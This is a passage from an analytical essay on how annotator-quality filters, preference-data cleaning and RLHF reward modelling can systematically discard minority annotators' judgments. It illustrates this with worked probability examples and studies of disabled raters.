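The project computes κ for every pair of annotators and averages each person's scores. The formula doesn't use true labels, but treating the average as a quality score assumes that competent annotators agree. Hovy and colleagues also point out that dropping the person who agrees least always raises overall agreement, however good her work was, so the procedure has no natural stopping point until only one annotator is left.

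### A faithful minority against a panel of five

The effect on people with a minority view is easy to calculate. Suppose a large pool of annotators labels messages as offensive or fine. A fifth of them share one outlook, the rest share another, and the two outlooks lead to opposite labels on 20% of the messages. Everyone reads carefully and answers honestly. The project scores each annotator by comparing her labels with the majority vote of an independent panel of five, drawn at random from the same pool.

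On a divisive message, the minority view wins only if at least three of the five panellists hold it. The probability of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or 5.8%. Annotators from the majority therefore agree with the panel on 80% + (20% × 0.942) = 98.8% of all messages. Those from the minority agree on 80% + (20% × 0.058) = 81.2%. If each person has labelled enough messages for the averages to show, removing the lowest-scoring fifth of annotators removes the minority and nobody else.

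The choice of score makes little difference to the ranking. For the table, I assume that the two labels are equally common and that the minority dissents equally often from each.

| Score | Majority annotator | Minority annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a panel of five | 98.8% | 81.2% |
| MACE competence, with the majority's labels taken as true | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| CrowdTruth worker quality, after one round | 0.97 | 0.79 |
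| Average kappa | 0.92 | 0.68 |

MACE's figure is low because the model can only explain the annotator's dissent on 20% of messages as spamming. A spammer who chooses between two labels at random is right half the time, so MACE estimates that she was spamming on 40% of messages.

After the removal, the data would look better by the usual standard, because agreement between two randomly chosen annotators would rise from 93.6% of messages to 100%. But the data would no longer show that a fifth of the messages were contested.

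Weighting people instead of removing them doesn't preserve the minority view either. A simplified form of Dawid and Skene's method gives each person one accuracy score and each message a definite label. A majority annotator with 98.8% accuracy multiplies the odds of the label they choose by about 85, while a minority annotator with 81.2% accuracy multiplies them by about 4.3. Three minority annotators therefore lose to two from the majority by about 90 to 1. The minority view prevails only if at least four of the five panellists hold it, which happens 0.7% of the time. In the next round, the scores are further apart and all five must hold it, which happens 0.03% of the time.

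In the terms used for robots, these annotators were at first outvoted, and then discounted when the competence score lowered their weight. The lower weight also applies to messages on which the two groups agree. If a minority annotator notices an obscure slur that most people have missed, her answer counts for less because of her views on other messages.

The example is deliberately unfavourable to filtering because it contains no spammers. Someone who tosses a coin for every message would agree with the panel only half the time, so a 60% cut-off would remove him and keep the minority. Real carelessness is harder to separate from disagreement. A majority annotator who tosses a coin on 36% of messages and reads the rest gets the same 81.2% as a minority annotator who reads them all. If the groups differed on more than about 53% of messages, minority annotators who read every message would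 score below someone who tosses a coin for every message.

### What filtering did to two real datasets

Testing whether real filters remove spammers or dissenters requires data in which the spammers are still present and labelled. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found two they could use. In most of the others, spammers had never been identified or their answers were no longer available.

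In DICES-350, 123 people each rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. Its creators marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other dataset is a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of such work. Its researchers marked 40 of the workers as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues scored everyone with MACE, CrowdTruth and average kappa, then removed the lowest scorers in growing numbers. For comparison, they also removed people at random.

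They first measured how accurately each method separated spammers from other people. Removing nobody already classifies 85% of the DICES raters correctly, because 104 of the 123 were not spammers. A filter improves on this only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the survey, no method improved accuracy at any cut-off. On DICES, MACE and kappa improved it when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters and did best at about 2–4%, while CrowdTruth quickly fell below 85%. Four per cent of 123 is about five people, so even the best setting left most of the 19 spammers in.

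This measure gives equal weight to removing an honest annotator and keeping a spammer. A project with plenty of annotators and a simple task might reasonably accept more wrongful removals. To measure the effect on the labels, Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's average rating in the filtered data with its average among all the people not marked as spam. On the survey, the gap between these averages changed little while a method removed fewer than 5% of people, and then it grew. On DICES, CrowdTruth widened the gap much faster than the other methods. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of answers the most, although it was designed to preserve disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on tasks where variety matters.

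The results were poor because real spammers did not behave in the way the scores are designed to detect. Most could not be told apart from other annotators by their scores or by how varied their answers were. Those who stood out were less random than honest annotators, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. On a safety task where most conversations are harmless, a person who always clicks "safe" will often agree with the majority, possibly more often than someone who reads every conversation and has unusual views.

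Tests with artificial spammers support this explanation. When Fleisig and colleagues added annotators who answered at random, all three methods were far better at finding them than doing nothing. When the spammers instead always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to find them on both datasets. MACE found them all on DICES but failed on the survey, where one answer was the most common for most questions. The spammers' answers there usually matched the ones MACE estimated to be correct, so it gave them high competence scores.

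The study uses only two datasets, and the survey asks for personal opinions, where a filter based on agreement is least justified. The spam labels are also judgments, and some may be wrong. For DICES, they were based on how long people took and on what *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes as "qualitative rater analyses". The study doesn't report which kinds of people the filters wrongly removed, though DICES records raters' demographic groups. It shows that agreement-based filters often remove people who were not spamming, but not that they remove a particular community.

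It is also unclear how often projects use these scores. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or checking. When projects reduced several answers to one label, they mostly used a majority vote, and only three datasets reported a probabilistic method of the kind Dawid and Skene introduced. A majority vote overrides the minority on each item but doesn't lower anyone's weight on the next. Dropping annotators is a separate step, which Klie and colleagues list among the recommended practices for handling people who repeatedly deliver poor work. One way they give to find such people is to measure how far each departs from the majority. They also found that papers often omit how the annotation was done, so the true frequency could be higher.

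### Why projects filter at all

Keeping everybody's answers can distort the results, because spam can hide a minority view as well as look like one. In both of Fleisig and colleagues' datasets, more than one participant in seven was marked as a spammer. If 15% of raters always click "safe" and a fifth of the honest raters consider a conversation unsafe, the unfiltered data will show 17% calling it unsafe instead of 20%.

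Errors matter more where questions do have right answers. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that 23.9% of the examples in TACRED, a well-known dataset about relations between people, organisations and places, have wrong labels. Models trained on such data learn the mistakes, and tests that use them misjudge how good a model is. (They also cite an estimate of up to 30% for GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled by emotion. There, it is less obvious what would make a label wrong.)

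MACE did well on the kind of task it was built for. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or which of two events came first. The competence scores from its best version correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each annotator got right. For average kappa, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.80 on two tasks and only 0.13 on the third, where nearly everyone chose the same few labels. On tasks like these, a person who keeps disagreeing with the experts is usually making mistakes, so it makes sense to give her less weight.

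The same score causes trouble when it is applied to questions about what is offensive, polite or safe. For these questions, a project can judge annotators by something other than their opinions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence such as the time spent on each item, or test questions with an unambiguous answer. Honest people sometimes fail these checks, but missing an instruction is better evidence of inattention than finding a joke offensive.

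### Inferring a label for each group

Some newer models try to account for both people's mistakes and their differences in view. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) replaces the single true label with a separate truth for each annotator, and still allows for error around it. But if each person answers each question only once, it is hard to tell how much of an unusual answer is her view and how much is a mistake. Separating the two requires something more, such as an assumption that people from the same group share a view.

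*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) modifies MACE so that each item has one true label per group, and an annotator who is trying gives her own group's label. Disagreeing with the majority no longer lowers her score if her group disagrees too, but the model still counts disagreement with her own group as spam.

The NUTMEG paper reports tests of its model on artificial data, where the true opinions are known. The data had 150 annotators, 80% in a majority and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five annotations, so each person labelled about 17 items on average. The groups disagreed on anywhere from none to all of the items, and the average rate of spamming ranged from 0 to 25%. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and two related models all became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions.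 NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's opinions, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the spam rate rose from zero to its maximum.

NUTMEG's competence scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, against 0.58 for MACE. Neither figure differed significantly between majority and minority annotators. MACE could still have penalized minority annotators as a group, because subtracting the same amount, say 0.3, from each of their scores would not change the correlation within that group.

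Small groups remain a problem. In a second experiment, with 10% spam and 20% of items divisive, NUTMEG needed five annotations per item to recover with 92% accuracy the opinions of a group that made up 30% of annotators. For a group of 10%, it would have needed more than 15. This is partly because random sampling often misses small groups. With five annotators drawn at random, a group of 10% has nobody on 59% of the items, and even with 15 it has nobody on about 21%. NUTMEG can estimate the missing opinions from the group's labels on items where the other groups gave similar labels, but these estimates are guesses about people who were not asked. Ivey and colleagues advise projects to make sure that each group covers enough items, which is cheaper than collecting more annotations from everyone.

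The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of how polite or offensive texts were, from annotators who had given their gender, age, race and education. They trained language models on the labels and tested how well the models predicted the spread of opinion in each group among new annotators. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted this better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or everyone's unfiltered answers. Even majority votes often beat the unfiltered answers, which is further evidence that raw annotations are noisy. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues think that opinions on offensiveness varied a great deal between individuals but not systematically between the groups they had.

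NUTMEG must be told in advance which group each annotator belongs to, so it requires personal information, and somebody has to decide which information is relevant. In the experiment on real data, Ivey and colleagues also left out groups that supplied 5% of the annotations or less, because there was too little data to train on. NUTMEG doesn't protect an outlook shared by people scattered across the recorded groups. People who have been stalked, for example, might recognise a threat in a message that looks friendly to others. If they are spread thinly across every age, race and gender, each is a lone dissenter within her group, and NUTMEG will lower her score much as MACE would.

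Ivey and colleagues suggest that a project without such information could group annotators by how they label, though they did not test this. Doing so might well identify the people who recognise the threats. It would probably also group together the spammers who always click "safe", since their labels match perfectly, and the project would then mistake those labels for a real point of view.

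## How reward models for chatbots lose minority concerns

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on annotators' comparisons of answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) describes RLHF as the predominant way to align language models and lists GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the systems that rely on it.

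A minority's concern can be lost at any of several steps between an annotator's comparison and the chatbot. Suppose a user asks for directions across a city to a hospital appointment. Answer A gives the fastest route. Answer B gives one that takes ten minutes longer but uses only stations with lifts. Of 100 people, 80 prefer A. The other 20 prefer B because they or someone they travel with cannot manage stairs.

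### What annotators can record

The 20 people in the minority can influence the reward model only if they are in the annotator pool. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors captures the result of an implicit rule for combining the contractors' preferences, not the preferences of society. Screening annotators can shrink the minority further, since a competence score based on agreement would rank the 20 below the 80 in the majority.

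The annotator then usually records only a choice between A and B. The record shows that 20 people chose B, but not that they needed lifts or that A would have been useless to them. If neither answer had mentioned lifts, their choices would have revealed nothing about stairs. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) criticise this format because human preferences are not simply binary. Their benchmark allows ties and attaches a written criterion to each comparison, so an answer can win on one criterion and lose on another.

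A project can also tell annotators what to value. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons and trained a family of open reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, a language model describes each comparison's type of task, how objective and how controversial it is, and which qualities users want in an answer. It also writes a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators check this material and judge by it. If the guideline for the hospital question lists accuracy, speed and clarity, an annotator who needs lifts is supposed to record A.

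The guidelines do improve benchmark results. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of using human annotators to select training data. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had the generated descriptions and guidelines, and by 3.2 points under the full protocol, which added tools such as search engines. Much of the gain may come from better fact-checking, which does not threaten anyone's preferences. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is more restrictive than asking people what they prefer, and that it "may not fully capture minority preferences".

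### Keeping only what people agree on

Some projects ask several people about each pair and drop the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose three people judge each of many similar pairs, and are drawn at random from the population in the hospital example, where 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B. All three choose A with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and all three choose B with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If the project keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, it keeps 52% of them, and B wins only 1.5% of those it keeps.

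Jin and colleagues removed 23% of the samples from their benchmark because the written criterion was too vague or "overly specific", and another 15% because the annotators reached no consensus. The annotators were three doctoral students in computer science. An overly specific criterion may be a bad one, but it may also be a concern that few people share, such as whether a route avoids stairs. Three people with similar training are not well placed to tell which it is.

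Jin and colleagues argue that the annotators' lack of diversity matters less because explicit criteria leave less room for cultural or individual differences. This is a reasonable defence of the consensus filter, since people who don't mind stairs can still judge which route has fewer of them. The argument doesn't apply to the earlier filter, which determined the criteria. The removals affected only the benchmark, so no reward model lost training data. But a benchmark without a criterion for stairs can't show that a reward model ignores them.

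### Fitting and optimising the score

Suppose the developers keep all 100 choices. The Bradley–Terry rule reproduces the 80/20 split when

r_A − r_B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. The fit is perfect, because the model correctly gives a randomly chosen person an 80% probability of preferring A. The minority loses out when the developers train the chatbot against this score. A policy, meaning the chatbot's rule for choosing answers, that only maximises reward will always give A.

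The usual training objective softens this a little. As *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sets it out, the objective subtracts a penalty when the chatbot moves away from its starting behaviour:

reward − c × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

Here c is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(1.39 / c), which equals 4 to the power 1/c. If the odds start even, the chatbot gives A 80% of the time at c = 1, the same share as in the population. At c = 0.5 it gives A 94% of the time, and at c = 0.1 it gives B about once in a million answers. Even at c = 1, the chatbot doesn't match answers to the people who need them, so someone who can't climb stairs still gets A four times out of five.

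More people are also outvoted than the 80/20 split suggests. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that the problem compounds for users in the minority on several matters at once, such as formality and level of detail. If people split 80/20 on three unrelated matters, only 51% are in the majority on all three, and with ten such matters, only 11% are in the majority on all ten.

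### Cleaning away disagreement

Preference data contain real mistakes, and researchers have developed many ways to remove them. Yeh and Li (2025) compare 13 in *Clean First, Align Later*. They call a label incorrect if it puts one answer first when the other is "genuinely preferable", so they assume that each pair has a better answer regardless of who is asking. One method trains eight reward models on the dataset and averages how far they score the chosen answer above the rejected one in each comparison. It then treats the 10% to 40% of comparisons with the smallest average gaps as mislabelled. Another method has six public reward models vote on each label. Yeh and Li then either delete the suspect comparisons or swap the chosen and rejected answers.

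A simple cleaner of this kind might delete every choice that the fitted model gives a probability below 0.25. In the hospital example, the model gives each choice of B a probability of 0.20, so the cleaner deletes all 20. If 26 people had chosen B, it would have kept all 26 choices.

The 80 remaining choices all favour A. A larger gap between the scores always fits them slightly better, so in practice something else limits it, such as a penalty on extreme scores. The table shows the consequences for a chatbot that started with even odds.

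| Treatment of the labels | Labels favouring B | Fitted gap | B's share of answers at c = 1 | B's share at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.39 | 20% | 5.9% |
| Keep only unanimous panels of three | 1.5% | 4.16 | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| Delete or swap choices below 0.25 | 0% | no finite value | approaches 0% | approaches 0% |

Cleaning therefore removes 20 votes and makes the reward model more certain about A, which weakens any protection the penalty gave B. Anyone who later examined the cleaned data would find no sign that people had disagreed.

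Cleaning can help by the usual measures. When Yeh and Li deleted the comparisons that most of the six reward models disagreed with, the resulting chatbot's average reward rose on all four datasets. On Anthropic's HH data, which contains comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, it rose from 6.00 to 7.29. But these scores came from another reward model, and GPT-4o judged the head-to-head contests between chatbots. If these models tend to favor the answers the majority prefers, deleting the minority's choices will look like an improvement.

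Liu and colleagues filter on a much larger scale, setting aside 14 million comparisons in all. One of their filters keeps a comparison only if its label agrees with a reward model trained on human-verified data, and also with either a group of language models or their best current reward model. Adding some of the discarded comparisons back with the winner and loser swapped raised their best model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were poor. This automatic filter did not directly delete people's choices, because Liu and colleagues had placed all the originally human-labelled comparisons in an earlier stage. In that stage, however, language models and annotators re-judged comparisons from a pool that included them. Liu and colleagues caution that not all the discarded pairs are incorrect or useless, and suggest studying why their process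 removed them.

Two methods from 2026 build the cleaning into training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which uses ratings of single answers and places each question and answer at a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It matches people's ratings with the model's predictions for similar texts, but only for a set fraction of the data. It leaves out the ratings that are hardest to match, which the researchers describe as those where "the preference contradicts the consensus in the representation space". A low rating for a fast route with stairs would contradict the consensus if most people had rated similar routes highly.

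The same paper reports the results of running a standard error-detection program on five public datasets. The program flagged below 4% of samples in HelpSteer as possibly noisy, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. People had labelled all three of these datasets. Carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain the two higher figures.

CleanRM, from largely the same group, goes further in recognising reasonable disagreement. It assumes that each answer has a "true preference" of 0 or 1, and that the observed rating differs from it with a probability that varies from answer to answer. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. In one, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and an answer changes the time to 2 PM, so nearly everyone rates it as worse. In the other, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They call both answers appropriate and say neither criterion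 is "universally dominant". Yet they suppose the true preference favours practical help, and treat ratings from people who place more value on emotional support as possible noise.

In context, "true preference" is a technical term for whatever the method is trying to recover. A small set of "clean" ratings, from experts or repeated annotation, fixes what that is. Suppose 20% of people like the empathetic answer, and the clean ratings lead the method to conclude that a fifth of people will record a like for such an answer even when the true preference is 0. If it also estimates that nobody records a false dislike, its estimate of the true share of likes is

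(0.2 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2 − 0) = 0

The correction has removed everyone who liked the answer. This result depends heavily on who supplies the clean ratings. If one in five of those raters had valued empathy, the method could have estimated that none of the likes were false and kept the 20% who liked the answer.

These papers cover research methods and open models. They don't establish which cleaning methods the developers of the leading chatbots use.

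### Hidden context

A reward model normally takes in a question and an answer but no information about the person who judged them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but badly harms those who need the grant to afford college.

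Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by one unit for each of 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. On average, mentioning it is worth (0.2 × 20) − (0.8 × 1) = 3.2 units. If the benefit were half a unit instead, the average would be −0.7. People's choices would split 80/20 against mentioning the grant in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons could distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any deterministic method and any number of comparisons, there are some preferences for which the method will fail to rank answers by their average utility.

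They also prove that the standard method instead ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a small penalty on extreme scores, and a model that can assign any score to any answer.

With two answers, the majority's favourite has the higher Borda count, but with three it may not. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most people prefer A and A would have won if the developers had left out C.

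In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) treat the voting rule as something developers can choose, because the loss function, which measures how badly the model fits the data, determines the rule. They develop loss functions for other rules, including Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many rivals each beats in a majority vote. Changing the rule may alter the three-way result, but A also wins under Copeland's rule when there are only two answers.

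The standard method does rank answers by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. A need for lifts breaks this condition because it matters enormously for some routes and not at all for others. Average utility isn't ideal either, because it can cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

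One proposed reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the input affects people's judgments. The test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. For one version of the model, the question and answer accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it was trained on the helpfulness half, 77% on the harmlessness half, and only 53% on both.

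The error-detection program flagged 39% of the samples in this dataset, and some of those may be sound judgments that annotators made under the other instruction. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues would not distinguish these from errors, because their definition of hidden context includes irrational choices as well as differences in values. A wide distribution could reflect either, so it is as ambiguous as a robot's low β.

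### What happens to an attribute the score leaves out

Optimising a chatbot's reward can leave a minority worse off than before training. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a score that covers only some of them. The person prefers more of each attribute, and each has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

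They prove that if the machine settles on the state with the highest score, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the resources to raise an attribute the score includes. That would increase the score, so the machine could not have reached the highest one.

In a chatbot's answer, the limited resource might be space. Suppose answers can be 100 words long, and the score rewards directions and journey times but not mentions of lifts. Replacing fifteen words about lifts with more about directions or journey times could always raise the score, so training that fully optimises the score removes them. Before that training, the chatbot might have mentioned lifts occasionally.

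Losing an attribute may not matter much if the gains elsewhere are large enough, but their second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough before it reaches its minimum. In their example, a content recommender has four attributes, and its designers can include any two in the score. Whichever two they choose, optimisation eventually leaves total utility lower than at the start.

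Chatbot training only partly fits these assumptions. The theorem assumes a fixed score that is fully optimised, but developers revise their reward models and penalise large departures from the starting behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the score regularly, or keeping the omitted attributes constant, can prevent the loss under further assumptions. The theorem also covers only one person's utility, whereas in a population the majority could keep gaining while the people who need lifts lose.

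The score must also omit the attribute entirely. If the reward model learned from a few comparisons to give lifts even a small positive weight, the theorem would not apply, although the chatbot might still say little about lifts. A data cleaner that deletes those comparisons could reduce the weight to zero.

### Do large reward models still have missing concepts?

Developers usually build reward models from large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text and have no short list of features. Comparing a modern reward model with a kitchen robot that has three features may therefore seem wrong. The reward model very probably has some representation of lifts, grief and student aid. If so, the 20 people who chose B were outvoted even though the model had the relevant concepts.

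This is largely right for familiar concerns. Any one person's preferences about the hospital question probably lie within the reward model's hypothesis space, because the model could easily learn to score B above A. But it cannot score A higher for one person and B higher for another when both ask the same question in the same words. A larger model wouldn't help, because the Borda result already assumes a model that can represent every possible way of scoring the answers. A user who mentions her wheelchair changes the input, and she may get a better answer if the training data taught the model how to use such information.

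A more detailed representation can make people's judgments harder to fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from answers that the model cannot tell apart, and the other from disagreement that no single score can fit. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To fit all three results, the model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by ln 2, which is impossible. A model that could not distinguish A from C would not face this conflict, though it would make other errors. In experiments on artificial data and three real datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

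The hospital example involves neither kind of error, because a single score fits an 80/20 split exactly. A reward model can therefore have no avoidable error and still lead the chatbot to ignore a fifth of its users.

A richer hypothesis space also makes a reward model more likely to misread people's preferences, as Bobu and colleagues expected for robots. If the routes with lifts in the training data also tend to involve fewer changes of train, the model might attribute some people's choice of those routes to a dislike of changing trains, and favour a direct route with stairs over a route with lifts and one change.

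Large reward models pick up misleading cues. Liu and colleagues report that, on a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad answers, an earlier model with 70 billion parameters chose correctly 92.1% of the time in the easiest condition and 54.0% in the hardest. One of their own models, with only 8 billion parameters and carefully filtered training data, scored 97.0% and 86.5%. Careful filtering can therefore reduce misreading as well as cause it. However, researchers already knew about style bias and had a test for it, whereas they have no such test for a concern that nobody has thought of.

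*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites two studies as evidence that models mispredict minority annotators' preferences even when they predict the majority's well. The models may lack the concepts needed to represent those preferences, but they may also have had too few examples from the minority, or the majority's examples may have outweighed the minority's when the data were pooled.

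To help separate these explanations, researchers could freeze the reward model's internal representation, train a new scoring layer only on choices by people who need lifts, and test it on new routes where lifts and the number of changes are no longer correlated. If the new layer predicted these people's choices well, the representation already contained the necessary information, and pooling or cleaning caused the problem. If it failed despite plenty of data but succeeded once the researchers added a feature for lifts, the representation probably lacked that concept.

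Simulated annotators could help show whether data cleaners mostly delete mistakes. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 60 simulated annotators in three equal groups, which prefer concise, detailed or technical answers with 80–85% consistency. Because the researchers assigned the groups themselves, they could use such data to check whether a cleaner deletes lapses within each group or one group's real preferences. With real people, they could ask those whose choices the cleaner deleted to judge the same pairs again, along with similar ones. If most of the deleted choices came from people with a shared need, and those people made the same choices again, it would be hard to justify calling those choices noise.

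## Which groups' judgments differ, and which go missing

A filter that deletes dissenting labels does more damage if the dissenters share a situation, such as needing lifts, than if each has an unusual taste. To find out whether they do, researchers compare the labels different groups give to the same material. A gap between two groups' ratings shows that they answer the same question differently, but not whether the question left out something one group cared about, because a rating comes without a reason. To find that out, researchers have to read what annotators write in their own words, interview them or offer them new categories.

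### Different answers to the same question

Disabled people's ratings of hostile comments are a clear example of a group disagreeing with others while using the same terms. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) gave 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people definitions of toxicity and ableism (prejudice against disabled people), then had them rate social media comments from 1 to 10 for each. Of the 200 comments, 175 were ableist and 25 were not.

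| Average rating | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the ableist comments | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Ableism of the ableist comments | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Toxicity of the other comments | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Ableism of the other comments | 2.23 | 2.25 |

Disabled raters scored the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled raters did, or roughly half a standard deviation. The two groups rated the other comments almost identically, so the disabled raters weren't stricter in general. A random sample of comments would probably show a smaller gap, because Phutane and colleagues had searched for posts in which disabled people were already calling something ableist. Three commercial toxicity filters gave the ableist comments average scores between 3.3 and 4.0, well below either group's average.

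Earlier research found similar gaps for other groups. Ivey and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Sap and others showed conservative annotators are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites 2022 work by Goyal and others in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other people did. The effects seem to be strongest when the text is about the annotator's own group, according to a literature review in *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

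In all these cases the groups used the same label, so a project could preserve the difference in their judgments by counting the labels differently, without adding a new concept.

### Concerns with no box on the form

In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 online focus groups in which 56 disabled people asked a chatbot for stories about people with disabilities and discussed what it wrote. Participants rarely called the stories offensive or toxic. In one story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross a street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him across. A participant who uses a wheelchair said of such stories that "there was very little sense of someone's own autonomy, self-interest, or desire". He described people in grocery stores pushing his wheelchair out of their way without his consent.

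Suppose this man had rated the story on a form that asked only whether it was toxic, hateful or insulting. He might honestly have answered no three times, and so might nearly everyone else. His competence score would stay high, a data cleaner would find nothing suspicious, and a reward model would learn that the story was fine. The learner would have misread him without receiving any input it couldn't explain. Safeguards that look for disagreement would miss the problem because his recorded answers matched the other raters'.

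Gadiraju and colleagues took the follow-up survey's questions about toxic, hateful and insulting content from earlier annotation work. They added questions about stereotypes, misinformation and satisfaction with how the story represented disability, because people in a pilot study had chosen "stereotype" more often than "toxic" or "hateful". When asked what else the form should include, participants suggested 33 further criteria, among them "violation of autonomy", "stripping of identity", "assumptive" and "dehumanizing". Some of these overlap with the existing questions ("hurtful" is close to "insulting"), so the number overstates how many concepts were missing. Participants also wanted to keep the old questions.

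Many of these participants already had precise words for what bothered them. Several spoke of "inspiration porn", a term widely used among disabled people for stories that turn them into inspiration for a non-disabled audience. In one chatbot story of this general kind, a man with no legs became such a successful comedian that he could buy two new ones. The participants understood the problem and could explain it to each other, but the standard form had no place to record it. Carmita Wood's case may have been similar.

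The focus groups can't show how common the problem is. Gadiraju and colleagues had no non-disabled comparison group, and they used the survey ratings only to prompt reflection. People who talk in groups of three may also pick up each other's vocabulary. But the finding extends beyond one chatbot. In *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack (2024) reports that 25 disabled people in eight focus groups repeatedly found the same reductive archetypes in AI-generated images.

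Written reasons also preserve detail that a rating loses, even when the form has a suitable label. Phutane and colleagues collected over 800 explanations alongside the scores. One of their ableist comments was "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?" A language model's explanation was that the comment suggests people make up their disabilities "for social gain". A disabled participant described the harm more bluntly: "It's like basically being called a liar." People can register this objection in the ableism score, but an objection to pity or to a slur could produce the same score, so a model trained only on the scores would have no direct information about which objection people meant.

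*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) separates two decisions that determine how much a form can miss. The form's designers choose how broad a question to ask, from "which answer is better?" to "is this answer honest?" They also choose whether to define their terms in detail or let annotators interpret them. A broad question excludes no concern, but it doesn't record why an annotator preferred an answer. Asking about something specific records more of the reason, but only if the designers thought of it. Detailed definitions further narrow what the form can capture, because the project then treats departures from the official meaning as noise or poor work.

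The DICES safety ratings show how a form with specific questions can distort or lose an objection it doesn't list. In the 350-conversation part of the dataset, raters answered 16 questions, most of them about harmful content, unfair bias and breaches of policy. As *DICES Dataset* explains, the project counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to at least one question. By this rule, just over 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A rater who objected to something outside the 16 questions had to stretch one of them to fit or be recorded as having no objection. Nobody can tell from the ratings how many of the "safe" ones came from raters with such an objection.

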